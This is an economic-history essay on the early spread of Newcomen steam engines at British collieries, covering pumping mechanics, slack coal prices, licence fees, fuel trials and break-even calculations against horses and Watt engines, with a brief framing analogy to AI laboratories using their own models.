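# Why Newcomen engines spread first at coal mines, and what that suggests about AI laboratories using their own AI

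## How the Newcomen engine worked and why collieries needed it

The Newcomen engine, or atmospheric engine, was the first steam engine to do regular heavy work. Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Dartmouth in Devon, built one near Dudley in the English Midlands in 1712 to pump water out of a coal mine, and for sixty years nobody built a better one. It burned a great deal of coal because it turned less than one per cent of the heat in the fuel into work. *The Extent of Steam Power Diffusion in Britain, 1774–1800* (Kitsikopoulos, 2023) reports that over the first three-quarters of the eighteenth century the engine nevertheless came to dominate the drainage of British collieries (coal mines with their works) and was about level with water power in metal mines, while most other trades hardly used it.

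The usual explanation for why Newcomen engines spread first at collieries is that they burned a lot of fuel, and a colliery could run them very cheaply on small coal it could not sell. But flooded pits and the lack of a better pump may have been enough to bring engines to the coalfields anyway. People now ask the same question about AI because the laboratories that develop AI models use them heavily to develop the next ones. Like the collieries, they seem to be an industry that is the first big user of its own costly, imperfect machine.

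### From Savery to Watt

In 1698 Thomas Savery, a gentleman inventor also from Devon, patented a way of raising water "by the impellant force of fire", and a year later he had the patent extended by twenty-one years. His machine had no piston. Steam condensed in a closed vessel, the resulting vacuum drew water up a pipe, and fresh steam at high pressure then pushed the water higher. Savery advertised the machine to mine owners in a book called *The Miner's Friend*, but it failed in mines. Ferguson explains in *The Origins of the Steam Engine* (1963) that metalworkers of the day could not make vessels that held steam at several atmospheres, and that the machine was practical only for low lifts of about thirty feet, into tanks and fountain reservoirs.

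Newcomen spent about ten years on a different design. The Dudley engine of 1712 is the earliest that historians can document well, though he may have tried others in Cornwall before it. Savery's patent on raising water by fire was worded so broadly that Newcomen had to work under it, and from about 1715 a London syndicate, the Proprietors, licensed his engines for a yearly fee. After the patent expired in 1733, anyone could build a Newcomen engine without paying. In 1769 James Watt patented his improvement, a separate vessel for condensing the steam. His first successful engines were at work from about 1775 and did the same pumping on much less coal.

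### One stroke of the engine

A Newcomen engine has a heavy beam pivoted at its middle, like a seesaw, in the wall of an engine house. A piston hangs by a chain from one end of the beam, inside an upright cylinder that is open at the top and has a boiler underneath. The pump rods hang from the other end and run down the shaft into the mine. The rods are heavier than the piston, so when the engine is at rest, the pump end of the beam is down and the piston is at the top of its cylinder.

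A stroke begins with steam filling the cylinder below the piston. The steam is barely above the pressure of the outside air, so it pushes the piston very little. As Rolt and Allen point out in *The Steam Engine of Thomas Newcomen* (1977), the piston is pulled up by the weight of the pump rods, which hang from the other end of a beam. The rising piston helps to draw in the steam. The steam valve then shuts and a jet of cold water sprays into the cylinder, condensing the steam and leaving a partial vacuum. The air above the piston now presses harder than what remains below, so the piston goes down, tipping the beam and raising the rods, which lift water. When the valve lets steam in again, the pressures even out, the water in the cylinder drains off, and the rods sink back. Pegs on another rod hanging from the beam work the valves, so the engine can repeat the cycle by itself.

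The 1712 engine had a cylinder 21 inches across. Ferguson puts the working vacuum at about half an atmosphere, enough to lift a load of one and a quarter tons. He estimates the power at about six horsepower if the engine made fourteen strokes a minute. The Hopkin Thomas Project's *The Newcomen Engine* gives twelve strokes a minute, each lifting ten gallons from a depth of 153 feet, or about five and a half horsepower. The true pace may have been slower. Rolt and Allen argue that the first boilers made steam so poorly that Newcomen fitted a float to hold back each stroke until the boiler had recovered, and the "prolonged pause" they describe is hard to fit into a five-second cycle.

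Most of the avoidable waste happened in the cylinder. The cold jet that condensed the steam also chilled the cylinder walls, so part of the next charge of steam condensed on them until they were hot again. Every stroke therefore wasted the coal burned to raise that steam. Watt's separate condenser avoided the problem by keeping the cylinder hot and the condenser cold. Newcomen's jet was still an advance on an earlier design by the French inventor Denis Papin, which relied on cold water thrown over the outside of the cylinder. Ferguson reckons that spraying the water inside raised the rate from three or four strokes a minute to twelve or fourteen.

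The engine also pulled in only one direction. Because a chain cannot push, all the power came from the piston's downward stroke, and the weight of the rods returned it to the top. This suited a pump, which lifts, drops and lifts again, and can pause between strokes. A corn mill or a spinning machine needs a shaft that turns steadily. In the middle of the century, manufacturers who wanted rotation from steam could use an engine to pump water up to a reservoir and let it fall on a waterwheel. James Pickard did not patent a crank and flywheel for the purpose until 1780, and even then the motion was rough. So for most of the century the natural customers for an engine were people who needed to raise water, whatever they paid for coal. This explains why engines spread at mines before mills, but not why they spread at coal mines before tin and copper mines.

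### Water, tunnels and horses

Miners take the shallow coal first. As they follow a seam down, water constantly comes in from the rock and from old workings, and below a certain depth they have to lift it out.

Depth had become a serious problem on Tyneside by 1700. *The First Steam Engines in the Durham Coalfield* (Hughes, 1949) shows output falling between 1696 and 1710 from 886 "tens" to 727 at Gateshead and from 1,147 to 673 at Whickham, two manors whose shallow seams had supplied the previous century's boom. A ten was ten chaldrons, or roughly 26 tons. Owners knew that deeper seams lay near the river, but all attempts to reach them, including those at Gateshead Park and Heaton, had failed because of water. The owners' mining engineers, known as viewers, reported the problem. One, quoted in *The knowledge economy and coal* (Jacob, 2014), described a Northumberland seam as "exceeding good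 and clear, but not winnable, without a fire engine", the contemporary name for Newcomen's machine. Metal miners also struggled with water. *Before the steam engine*, a history of elm-tree pumps, quotes a description of the country round Redruth in Cornwall in 1695, with a hundred mines, some at work and others lost to the water.

In hilly country the best way to drain a mine was a tunnel, which miners called an adit, a level or a sough. They dug it into the hillside from low ground, sloping gently up to the workings, so that the water ran out by itself. The expense came at the start. John Lowe of Denby in Derbyshire spent between £900 and £1,000 on one in the early 1690s, and according to a letter of 1693 it drained as much coal as he would mine in forty years. But a tunnel drains only what lies above its mouth. Clavering and Rounding's *Early Tyneside Industrialism* describes one at Winlaton,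 west of Newcastle, that probably drained much of a second seam in one part of the hill but drained only the top seam in another, because the coal there sloped down below the tunnel.

For anything lower, owners used horse gins, in which horses walked in a circle to turn a drum that wound tubs of water up the shaft or drove a pump. A gin needed no stream or hillside, and an owner could add horses as the water increased, but the expense limited how many he could use. In 1717 George Liddell, a Durham coalowner, described a pit at Farnacres that he had sunk to within three yards of the coal, roughly 150 feet below the drainage level. There he met 80 hogsheads of water an hour, "more than we could afford to draw with horses", and gave up. A hogshead held about 52 gallons, so lifting that water would have taken a little over three horsepower, before any loss in the gear. Because the water came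 in day and night, the horses would have had to work in relays, and he would have needed perhaps ten at the very least for this one pit. At its stated rate, the Dudley engine could have raised more than 130 hogsheads an hour from that depth.

The price of coal therefore partly determined how deep a mine could be drained with horses. Jacob quotes an eighty-five-year-old miner who recalled in 1749 that men had once been unable to reach the coal in a certain mine because horses were the only means of drawing the water, "coals not being so valuable then as now". A rise in the price of coal could make a wet seam worth draining with any machine, even one that used a lot of fuel.

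### The coal mills of the north-east

Some collieries had a coal mill, a waterwheel or stack of waterwheels that drove pumps in a mine shaft. It was stronger than the horse gin and burned no coal. Coalowners in Northumberland and Durham built coal mills through the seventeenth century. Little of them remains above ground, and Sitelines' *Ravensworth, Coalmill* reports only five surviving sites in the country.

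Co-Curate's *Ravensworth Coalmill*, which reproduces the official description of the site, shows how large these water-powered mills could be. The Liddell family's mill at Ravensworth, south of Gateshead, had three linked wheels, each about 7 metres across, with one on timber posts, one at ground level and one in an underground chamber. A channel about 3 kilometres long supplied the water. The wheels produced about 20 horsepower, more than three times the power of Newcomen's 1712 engine, and were part of a scheme to drain almost 100 hectares. The mill ran for about seventy years and stopped only around 1750, a generation after the first steam engines reached the district.

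A coal mill had to be built where there was water to drive it, and water power was scarce. Clavering and Rounding find that ironworks, corn mills and collieries along the Derwent, a tributary of the Tyne, were already using much of the available power by the reign of James I. When the colliery at Winlaton flooded, probably in 1638, its owner Sir William Selby diverted water from the river to drive more wheels. This left a neighbour's corn mill dry, and the neighbour sued him. The case lasted six years. The settlement gave Winlaton the whole river until the colliery closed, after which the neighbour could use it to drain his own mine, because the Derwent could not supply both mines at once.

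Deeper seams were harder to drain because each one needed another stage of lifting. At Stella, next to Winlaton, a tunnel drained the top seam. A mill raised water from the second seam to the tunnel, and other machinery raised it from the third seam to the second. Another set of pumps replaced part of this machinery when it proved too weak. According to a description from 1712, the year of the Dudley engine, the whole system was worn out and had long been abandoned.

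In his letter about Farnacres, Liddell asked for an engine, though he knew what waterwheels could do. He was writing from Ravensworth Castle, about 600 metres from his family's coal mill, which was then still working. His letter compares the engine only with horses, which suggests that a waterwheel was not an option at Farnacres. An engine could work at any pit, with or without a stream, and builders could make it bigger. According to Ferguson, later engines had cylinders seven feet across and produced well over 100 horsepower. The official description of Ravensworth likewise attributes the mill's end to engines that could drain to a greater depth. Collieries therefore had a good reason to want an engine apart from cheap fuel, though this doesn't show that they could afford to run one.

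### Duty, slack and opportunity cost

Engineers measured an engine's fuel efficiency by its duty, the number of pounds of water it raised one foot for each bushel of coal it burned. The Dudley engine lifted 100 pounds of water 153 feet with each stroke, which is 15,300 foot-pounds of work. If we assume, for illustration, that it made 300 strokes per bushel, its duty would be 4.59 million. An engine with twice the duty would need half as much coal to do the same pumping.

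The value of that saving depends on the price of the coal. Cutting and sorting coal leaves dust and small pieces, called slack, which often found no buyer in the eighteenth century. Burning unsaleable slack had little opportunity cost, meaning what a thing would have earned in its best other use. Similarly, a joiner who heats his workshop with offcuts and sawdust he would otherwise throw away pays nothing for the heat, so he has little reason to replace even a very wasteful stove. If a neighbour starts buying sawdust for animal bedding, every shovelful the joiner burns costs him what the neighbour would have paid for it.

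A colliery with unsaleable slack, or small coal, at the pithead (the ground at the top of the shaft) had already paid to dig it and gave up no income by burning it. Even good coal was cheapest at the pithead, because nobody had yet paid to cart or ship it, so an engine burning saleable coal there still had a large advantage over one in a distant town. Burning any coal meant giving up the price it would fetch at the pithead, and for slack that price could change with the market. In the early 1650s the men who leased Winlaton Colliery were failing financially, partly because its coal was too small for London. Such coal could be sold abroad until a Dutch blockade closed the outlets.

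## What colliery accounts and witnesses say about the price of slack

The price of slack varied from mine to mine. At some it was worth so little that the miners left it underground, while at others limeburners paid cash for it. Whether an engine's fuel was nearly free therefore depended on whether there were buyers near the colliery, and on how much slack was left after they had bought all they wanted.

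### How much slack there was, and where it went

In November 1812 the viewer at Heaton Colliery, near Newcastle, estimated how much of his coal would end up as slack, or small coal. According to the *Heaton Colliery Journals*, he reckoned that an acre of the seam held 3,092 chaldrons. The men could get about 2,000 and would leave the rest in pillars. He took off a tenth of the 2,000 as small coal, a round figure for planning, which left 1,800 chaldrons of "ship coals" and more than 500 tons of small coal per acre. In the same entry he noted that the coal was hard and a very large proportion would be fit to ship if the men worked it properly, so the amount of slack also depended on how carefully they cut.

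Slack was hard to sell at a distance because a cart costs the same to hire whatever is in it. The accounts of Griff, a colliery near Nuneaton in Warwickshire that belonged to the Newdigate family, show how much carriage added to the price of coal. *Men and Mining in Warwickshire* (White 1970) gives the pithead price of large coal there as between 2.6 and 4 pence a hundredweight (a twentieth of a ton) in the main working periods from 1687 to 1730. In one week of March 1687, a load of Griff coal cost 7s. 2d. in Coventry, six miles away. Carriage accounted for 1s. 4d. of this, adding nearly a quarter to the pithead price. If slack was worth a quarter as much as large coal, the same carriage charge would have almost doubled its price.

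Other evidence suggests that carriage was more expensive. White cites an estimate by the historian J. U. Nef that the price of coal probably doubled with every two miles it travelled by land. Testimony from William Benson, a Coventry baker, in 1684 suggests a smaller rise. Coal from Hawkesbury cost him 7½ to 8 pence a hundredweight in summer, and coal from Bedworth, nearly three miles farther away, cost 10 to 12 pence. Scarcity probably explains some of that difference, because he was describing times when the Hawkesbury pits were idle. Even on the lowest of these figures, slack would soon have cost more to move than it was worth.

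In South Staffordshire, the coalfield where Newcomen built the Dudley engine, mine owners did not try to sell their slack. *A History of Coal Mining in Great Britain* describes how the Thick Coal there, a seam thirty or forty feet deep, was worked in the first years of the nineteenth century. Slack was "invariably left underground", where it was liable to catch fire by itself. To contain these fires, the owners divided the workings into chambers with walls of solid coal and kept the flow of air low. An engine could burn this slack without costing the owner a sale, and might even have made the mine a little safer. But somebody had to load the slack and wind it up the shaft, so using it took labour even where it had no price.

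White finds that in the early eighteenth century limeburners, the local workhouse and poorer households bought large quantities of Griff's slack, evidently known locally as "sleek", for cash or on short credit. Small coal also went nine miles to Stretton in exchange for lime. Such cheap coal may have travelled that far because the cart could return loaded with lime.

On Tyneside the poorest coal went to salt pans, where salters boiled sea water. When George Liddell wrote to the Proprietors in 1717 asking for an engine at Farnacres, he told them that none of the colliery's coal was fit for London. He said the best of it had to go abroad and the pans took the rest at half price. In the letter, which Hughes prints, he gave the average price as 7s. 6d. a chaldron, against 11 or 12 shillings at a good colliery. Liddell was bargaining for a low rent, so he had good reason to understate the coal's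 value, but even by his account the pans paid for the poorest of it. If the engine burned coal that the salters would have bought, its fuel cost the colliery the money from those sales.

### Horses, waterwheels and the engine at Griff

Griff is also the best-known case of an engine replacing horses, though retellings disagree about how many horses there were. The usual version begins with Newcomen offering the colliery an engine in 1711, but White could find no document to support this. Historians have taken much of the engine's early story from *Experimental Philosophy* by John Desaguliers, a lecturer on science, and *Annals of Coal Mining* relies on him for how the engine first came into use. Desaguliers wrote long after the event, and his book is not a colliery account.

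The Newdigate papers show that horses did only part of the drainage. A map of about 1705 marks waterwheels, a windmill, a windlass and horse gins at one colliery. The waterwheels were undershot, meaning that a stream pushed them from below, and they failed in floods and droughts. In 1705 Sir Richard Newdigate planned a very large overshot wheel, which water turns by falling on it from above, with a 2,179-yard channel to feed it. The estimated cost was just over £2,360.

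The terms for the first engine survive in the later licence. In April 1714 Newcomen agreed with Richard Parrott and George Sparrow of Staffordshire, who then leased Griff, to put up an engine at his own expense. It was to raise 70 hogsheads of water an hour from up to 47 yards below the drainage tunnel, and they were to pay him £7 a week, or £364 a year. That much pumping takes about 2.6 horsepower. If every horse on a gin gave a full horsepower for eight hours a day, eight horses could have done it, and the engine would have been cheaper only if each horse cost more than £45 a year. Real horses gave less and tired sooner. If the work took thirty horses, the engine would have been cheaper once each horse cost more than about £12 a year. The comparison therefore depends on the number of horses, and the retellings disagree about that number.

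The engine compares even less well with the overshot wheel. At 5 per cent, interest on the wheel's £2,360 outlay would have been £118 a year, just under a third of Newcomen's charge, and the wheel burned no coal. Repairs would have added something. On these figures the wheel would have been cheaper than the engine even if the engine's coal had been free, provided there was enough water to turn it. But somebody had to raise the £2,360 first. Sir Richard owed nearly £14,000 by the end of November 1703, much of it in loans he had to renew every year or two, and White finds that Warwickshire mining in general depended on very short-term borrowing. Newcomen charged nothing until his engine was up, and then a weekly rent. For a colliery short of both water and money, these terms may have mattered as much as the fuel.

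Only one set of accounts, covering 14 September 1728 to 13 September 1729, shows how much coal the Griff engines used. They burned 14.8 per cent of the colliery's output that year. For every 10,000 tons raised, that is 1,480 tons, which would have been worth between £320 and £490 at the pithead price of large coal, but nothing if it was slack that nobody wanted. The percentage may also be higher than usual. New collieries nearer Coventry had been taking Griff's customers since 1727, and White estimates that Griff's market shrank by two-thirds. An engine has to pump the same amount of water however much coal the miners raise, so its fuel becomes a larger share of output when sales fall.

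### What the Proprietors charged

An owner with worthless slack still had to pay the Proprietors in money. The full licence for Griff, which White reprints, is dated 7 March 1715 (1716 in the modern calendar, because the English year then began on 25 March). It covered three collieries for up to ninety-nine years. After a first half-year at £150, the partners, who now included Parrott's son Stonier, were to pay £420 a year while they worked one of the collieries and £840 while they worked two. They owed another £100 for every 5,000 stacks of coal (a stack was about a ton and a half) they sold above 20,000 in a year. They also had to open their books and pay seven shillings a week to an inspector who counted the coal. They were to pay for building any new engine, but it would belong to the Proprietors.

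Hughes found very different terms in the letters of Durham coalowners.

| Colliery | Yearly payment | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Griff, 1714 | £364 | £7 a week to Newcomen, who built the engine |
| Griff, 1716 | £420 | For one colliery; £840 for two |
| Park, Gateshead, 1715 | £300 | For 200 hogsheads an hour from 50 yards; more for extra water or depth |
| Farnacres, 1717 | £150 | Liddell's offer, which the Proprietors accepted; he was to buy the engine |
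| Newcastle, by 1717 | £350 | An offer from a Mr Ridley, which the engine's holder refused as too low |
| Edmonstone, Midlothian | £80 | Rent in the contract |

The £350 that appears in accounts of these royalties was thus a failed bid. Stonier Parrott, who had quarrelled with some of the Proprietors, alleged in 1725 that they charged some owners £400 and others only £20 for collieries that were as good and had as much water, and that they let some engines for nothing. He was campaigning against the patent and wanted to make it look bad, but the contracts for Griff and Edmonstone support what he said about how unequal the rents were.

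These sums were large relative to the value of the coal. In 1704–05, before it had an engine, Griff raised and sold 16,291 tons. On that output, £420 comes to about sixpence a ton, or between 8 and 12 per cent of the pithead price of large coal. At Farnacres, £150 on the 7,000 or 8,000 chaldrons that Liddell hoped to sell would have been about 5 per cent. Cheap slack did not reduce this charge, which ended only when the patent expired in 1733. Coalowners were anxious for it to end, and that May Sir Henry Liddell and another owner, Mr Wortley, formally objected to any renewal and retained counsel to oppose it.

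The licences also kept engines out of collieries whose owners wanted them. The one for Griff barred any other colliery within six miles from having an engine, which for a time shut out the partners' competitors between Coventry and Mancetter. At Farnacres, the Proprietors and Liddell agreed on the rent but not on whether he could move the engine if the colliery failed, because the Proprietors feared he would take it to a richer one. In February 1718 they also warned Liddell's partner, William Cotesworth, that an iron cylinder of the right size might take six months, and in 1719 a cylinder that reached Newcastle turned out to be meant for somebody else. They later objected that Liddell's engine might drain his neighbours' land as well as his own. By 1722 Liddell was trying to get out of his partnership with Parrott and Sparrow and complaining that two promising collieries lay unworked, though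 he would have had cheap coal to burn at Farnacres throughout.

### When fuel appears as a cost

Coal for pumping appears among collieries' costs, which suggests that pithead fuel was not free everywhere. In *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1740-1869*, Clark and Jacks bring together several historians' estimates of what collieries spent. Labour in the mine made up more than 42 per cent of costs, rent to the landowner about 9 per cent and fodder for horses 5 per cent. Coal for pumping and for the miners' own hearths made up 6 per cent, and the proportions changed little over the period. The 6 per cent includes coal that miners received as part of their pay, so the engines' share must have been smaller, though still large enough to be counted.

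The sum a bookkeeper enters for fuel can differ from the income the owner gave up by burning it. Suppose a colliery makes 2,000 tons of slack a year and its engine burns 1,000. If local buyers want only 500 tons, the engine's coal has no opportunity cost, even if the slack they buy sells at a good price. If they want 1,500 tons, the engine is burning 500 tons that they would have paid for. The bookkeeper might enter the same sum in both cases, using the selling price, the cost of raising the coal, or nothing at all. We can tell from the 6 per cent that these estimates gave a value to coal burned at the colliery, but not whether anyone would have bought it.

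The limeburners and the workhouse bought large quantities of slack at Griff, which shows that it had a price there, but not that they would have bought all of it. To work out what the engine's fuel cost, we would need to know how much slack was left over at the end of the year, and a record of sales doesn't include this.

Better transport could make surplus slack worth selling. White dates the growth of the Midland canals from 1769, and Warwickshire coal reached Banbury by water in 1778. Slack that cost an owner nothing to burn in 1720 might have been saleable sixty years later. But the change was uneven. By August 1800 Staffordshire coal was selling in Coventry and dominated the canal trade to Oxford, yet a few years later miners in the Thick Coal were still leaving their slack in the ground.

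Slack alone also may not have been enough to fuel the engines. If small coal made up a tenth of Griff's output, the share the Heaton viewer allowed, all of it would have met only about two-thirds of what the engines burned in 1728–29, and other people were buying some of it. Warwickshire coal may have broken up more easily than Heaton's, or the men may have cut it less carefully. Otherwise the engines must have burned some coal that was large enough to sell. The Griff figure is a share of total production, large and small coal combined, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

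## Fuel trials and the coal price at which the engine paid

An engine's fuel bill depends on how much coal it burns and what that coal is worth. The best early figures for a group of engines come from 1769, when the engineer John Smeaton examined fifteen working Newcomen engines around Newcastle. On average, they raised 5.59 million pounds of water one foot for each bushel of coal. At that rate, an engine doing one horsepower of work day and night burned about 116 tons a year. That much coal might cost £80 in a town several miles from a pit, and almost nothing at a colliery with slack it could not sell.

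### Smeaton's fifteen engines

The engines varied widely in efficiency. *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine*, by the nineteenth-century engineer William Pole, gives duties of 7.44 million for the best and 3.22 million for the worst, so the worst burned 2.3 times as much coal for the same work. Smeaton recorded the volume of water that an engine raised one foot on a bushel of coal burned in an hour. Later writers calculated the duties from his data, since Watt did not introduce that measure until a little later.

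Smeaton then built an experimental engine at his house at Austhorpe in Yorkshire. *The Making of Steam Power Technology* (Nuvolari, 2004) describes how Smeaton changed one part at a time until he found the best design. He put the results in a table that gave the right cylinder, stroke and pipes for an engine of any power. The engine he built in 1772 at Long Benton, near Newcastle, reached a duty of 9.45 million, 69 per cent above the 1769 average and 27 per cent above the best engine of that year. It still chilled its cylinder at every stroke, as Newcomen's had. Most owners near Newcastle had therefore been burning much more coal than Newcomen's design required.

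Cornish engines were only somewhat more efficient than those at Newcastle, even though coal came to Cornwall by sea from Wales and cost much more. Pole thought that people in Cornwall probably built and tended their engines with more care for fuel. In 1778 a committee tested two engines at the Poldice mine and found a duty of 7.04 million, and Smeaton's survey of Cornish engines the next year gave an average of 7.1 million. The Poldice figure is 26 per cent higher than the Newcastle average, but a bushel is a measure of volume, and Nuvolari gives its weight as 84 pounds for Newcastle coal and 94 pounds for the Welsh coal that Cornish mines burned. Per pound of coal, the Poldice engines did only about 12 per cent more work, and the high quality of Welsh coal may account for some of that.

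The Cornish engineers had tried to save fuel. Pole describes them making the fireplace smaller and then larger again, leading the flame round the boiler in a spiral, building boilers of granite, and using waste heat from smelting furnaces. He judged all these attempts failures, and found it odd that everyone had worked on the boiler rather than the engine. Expensive coal gave mine owners a strong reason to want a better engine, but decades passed before they got one.

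### From duty to pounds of coal

Duty can be converted to a fuel rate using Watt's horsepower of 33,000 foot-pounds a minute, or 1.98 million foot-pounds an hour. An engine with a duty of 5.59 million foot-pounds per bushel burns 0.354 of a bushel per horsepower-hour. At 84 pounds to the bushel, that is 29.75 pounds of coal, or about 30.

A pound of good coal gives off heat equivalent to about 9.7 million foot-pounds of work, so 30 pounds give off roughly 290 million. The average engine turned 1.98 million of this into useful work, slightly less than 0.7 per cent. A rule of thumb that Nuvolari takes from the economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann gives 0.84 per cent, because it assumes coal with about a fifth less heat.

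No comparable trials survive for the engines of 1712. *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (Allen 2010) begins its series of fuel rates with an early Newcomen engine that burned 44 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour in 1727. If that engine was typical, consumption fell by a third over the next forty years, but it may have been better or worse than most, since Smeaton's worst engine still burned 52 pounds in 1769. The Griff accounts for 1728–29 show what share of the colliery's coal the engines burned but not how much water they raised, so their duty can't be calculated.

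The table makes the trials comparable. Its figure for Watt's engines is an average for seventeen engines in Cornwall in 1793, which Pole accepted although no authenticated report supported it.

| Engine | Duty, million foot-pounds | Coal per horsepower-hour, lb | Coal for one horsepower all year, tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomen, 1727 | 3.8 | 44 | 172 |
| Newcastle, 1769, worst | 3.22 | 52 | 202 |
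| Newcastle, 1769, average | 5.59 | 30 | 116 |
| Newcastle, 1769, best | 7.44 | 22 | 87 |
| Poldice, 1778 | 7.04 | 26 | 103 |
| Smeaton's engine, 1772 | 9.45 | 18 | 69 |
| Watt engines in Cornwall, 1793 | 19.57 | 9.5 | 37 |

Kitsikopoulos (2017), in *British engineering skills in the age of steam*, compared 111 records of the fuel burned by working Newcomen and Watt engines with tables, published by two experts of the period, of the coal that engines of different power ought to need. He took a shrinking gap between the two as a sign that engineers were becoming more skilled. For the first 25 years after each type of engine appeared, the gap showed no consistent trend, and then it steadily narrowed. He puts this down to engineers learning on the job, after a period of getting used to an unfamiliar machine.

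For Newcomen engines, the 25 years run to the late 1730s. Falling fuel consumption is therefore unlikely to explain why collieries took up the engine in that period, although 111 records covering two types of engine could miss a small improvement. The finding also puts the first progress earlier than Pole did. He believed the engine hardly changed between about 1720 and Smeaton's work half a century later.

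### The yearly cost of an engine

*Comparative Costs of Leading British Steam Models in Relation to Water Power*, a paper on nineteenth-century engines, divides the yearly cost into interest, depreciation, repairs, the engineman's wages and fuel. Interest and depreciation together make up the capital charge, which covers the engine house and the labour of erecting the engine as well as the machine itself. Repairs and wages can be combined as upkeep. An owner before 1733 also paid for a licence, so the sum is:

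yearly cost = capital charge + licence + upkeep + (horsepower × hours run × coal per horsepower-hour × price of coal)

Only the last term depends on the price of coal. At the 1769 average, an engine running all 8,760 hours of the year burns 260,610 pounds of coal, or 116 tons, per horsepower. The next table gives the cost of that coal at different prices. The rows marked as examples use round figures, and the others use prices found by White and Hughes.

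| Coal | Price per ton | Yearly fuel cost of one horsepower |
|---|---|---|
| Example: a town away from the pits | 14s. | £81 |
| Hawkesbury coal bought by a Coventry baker, 1684 | 12s. 6d. to 13s. 4d. | £73 to £78 |
| Large coal at Griff pithead, 1687–1730 | 4s. 4d. to 6s. 8d. | £25 to £39 |
| Example: saleable coal at a pithead | 5s. | £29 |
| Average at Farnacres, 1717 | about 2s. 11d. | £17 |
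| Example: slack with a few buyers | 1s. | £6 |
| Slack that nobody would buy | nothing | nothing |

An owner in Coventry would have paid two or three times as much for fuel as one at the Griff pithead, even if both burned coal of the same quality. That difference, about £50 a year per horsepower at the example prices, comes entirely from the cost of transporting the coal. Burning worthless slack instead of saleable coal would have saved the colliery up to another £29.

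These sums use the fuel rate of 1769 with older prices. At the 1727 rate of 44 pounds per horsepower-hour, every figure in the last column would be nearly 50% higher. A more efficient engine would narrow the difference in fuel cost between places. Allen finds that the best pumping engines of 1847 burned 3 pounds per horsepower-hour, and he argues that the price of coal no longer affected whether such an engine was worth using. At that rate, one horsepower took less than 12 tons of coal a year, which cost £8 at 14s. a ton and £3 at 5s. The yearly saving per horsepower from being at a pithead had fallen from about £50 to about £5.

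### When a Watt engine became cheaper

To find the break-even coal price, set the yearly cost of the engine equal to the yearly cost of the alternative and solve for the price:

break-even price = (yearly cost of the alternative − capital charge − licence − upkeep) ÷ tons of coal burned in a year

If the alternative is another engine, which also burns coal, the break-even price is the extra yearly charge for the more efficient engine divided by the tons of coal it saves each year.

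Von Tunzelmann made this calculation for Watt and Newcomen engines in 1978. Nuvolari reports his results, which are prices per ton above which a Watt engine was the cheaper choice:

| Use | Buying a new engine | Replacing a working Newcomen engine |
|---|---|---|
| Pumping | 5s. 10d. | 11s. 3d. |
| Turning machinery | 7s. 10d. | 14s. |

The break-even coal price is higher for a replacement because the owner has already paid for the Newcomen engine, so the coal saved must cover the whole cost of the Watt engine. If he is choosing between two new engines, the saving has to cover only the extra cost of Watt's, which had more parts and needed more accurate work. The two pumping prices imply that a Newcomen engine's yearly capital charge was about half of a Watt engine's, if the engines otherwise differed only in the coal they burned.

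At Griff, large coal had cost between 4s. 4d. and 6s. 8d. at the pithead, a range that includes the 5s. 10d. at which a new Watt pumping engine began to pay. The Griff prices date from at least 45 years before Watt's engine went on sale, but even the highest would have had to rise by more than two-thirds to reach 11s. 3d., the price at which it paid to replace a Newcomen engine already in use. An owner who already had a Newcomen engine could therefore sensibly keep it, even if he had no free slack and it burned coal he could have sold at the ordinary pithead price.

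These break-even prices depend heavily on which engines are used to calculate them. *The early diffusion of the steam engine in Britain, 1700–1800* (Nuvolari, Verspagen and von Tunzelmann, 2011) explains that von Tunzelmann calculated the costs of "representative" engines at different coal prices, as John Kanefsky did in a separate 1979 study. Both concluded that the price of coal was the critical influence on the use of engines. *The Annual Cost of Watt vs. Newcomen Engines* (Kitsikopoulos, 2023) revisits the calculation and also finds that fuel consumption was very important in choosing between the two engines.

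Von Tunzelmann's representative engines were the best of their type. If his Newcomen engine burned 18 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, like Smeaton's of 1772, and his Watt engine a little over 6, an owner who could get only an average Newcomen engine, burning 30 pounds, would have saved about twice as much coal by choosing Watt's as von Tunzelmann's comparison implies. The break-even price for a new pumping engine would then have been about 2s. 10d. instead of 5s. 10d. The lower figure is below the pithead price of large coal at Griff, so it would matter a good deal whether the engine burned large coal or slack.

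Watt and his business partner, Matthew Boulton, also charged for the coal their engines saved. An owner who kept only two-thirds of the saving needed coal to cost 50 per cent more before the Watt engine paid. In Cornwall, the partners measured the saving against the two engines tested at Poldice. Pole notes that this standard left out Smeaton's improvements, which had raised duty by 40 or 50 per cent, and that people later complained about it. An average Watt engine of 1793 saved 17 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour compared with the Poldice engines, but would have saved only 8 or 9 compared with an engine improved by Smeaton. Smeaton's improvements alone could therefore have achieved roughly half the saving that the partners charged for.

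### Horses and waterwheels

For sixty years before Watt's engine became an alternative in the mid-1770s, collieries chose between a Newcomen engine, horses and, where there was enough water, a water wheel.

A waterwheel was usually cheaper than an engine. Kitsikopoulos (2023), in *Comparative Costs and the Diffusion of Steam and Water Power, 1800–1870*, finds that water was the cheapest source of power until 1800, and *Comparative Costs of Leading British Steam Models* finds that it remained so through the nineteenth century. An engine made sense where a wheel could not work, and there it competed with horses.

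Enough detail survives about Farnacres to attempt the comparison with horses. George Liddell gave up his pit there, about 150 feet below the drainage level, because of water that would have taken 3.15 horsepower to pump. His licence was to cost £150 a year. Suppose that he paid £1,000 for the engine, with money costing 5 per cent a year, and that the engine burned coal at the average rate of 1769. Suppose also that each horse cost £20 a year, including its driver and eventual replacement. These are round figures for illustration. Nuvolari gives Smeaton's estimate of a horse's power as 23,000 foot-pounds a minute, about 70 per cent of Watt's horsepower.

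If each horse worked eight hours every day of the year, the pit would have needed between 13 and 14 horses, costing £271. The licence and interest on the engine come to £200, so Liddell could have spent up to £71 on fuel before horses became cheaper. The engine would have burned 367 tons of coal, which gives a break-even price of 3s. 11d. a ton. In the next table, one assumption changes at a time.

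| Assumption changed | Break-even coal price per ton |
|---|---|
| None | 3s. 11d. |
| 10 per cent a year on the engine, to cover wear as well as interest | 1s. 2d. |
| Water 250 feet below the drainage level | 8s. 3d. |
| No licence to pay, as after 1733 | 12s. 1d. |
| 44 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, as in 1727 | 2s. 8d. |
| Horses at £15 a year | 2d. |
| Horses at £25 a year | 7s. 7d. |
| Pumping needed for only half the year, with horses hired for those months | none; the engine costs more even with free coal |

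Including repairs and the engineman's wages would lower all these prices somewhat. Nuvolari describes maintenance costs as almost negligible, but someone still had to feed the fire day and night.

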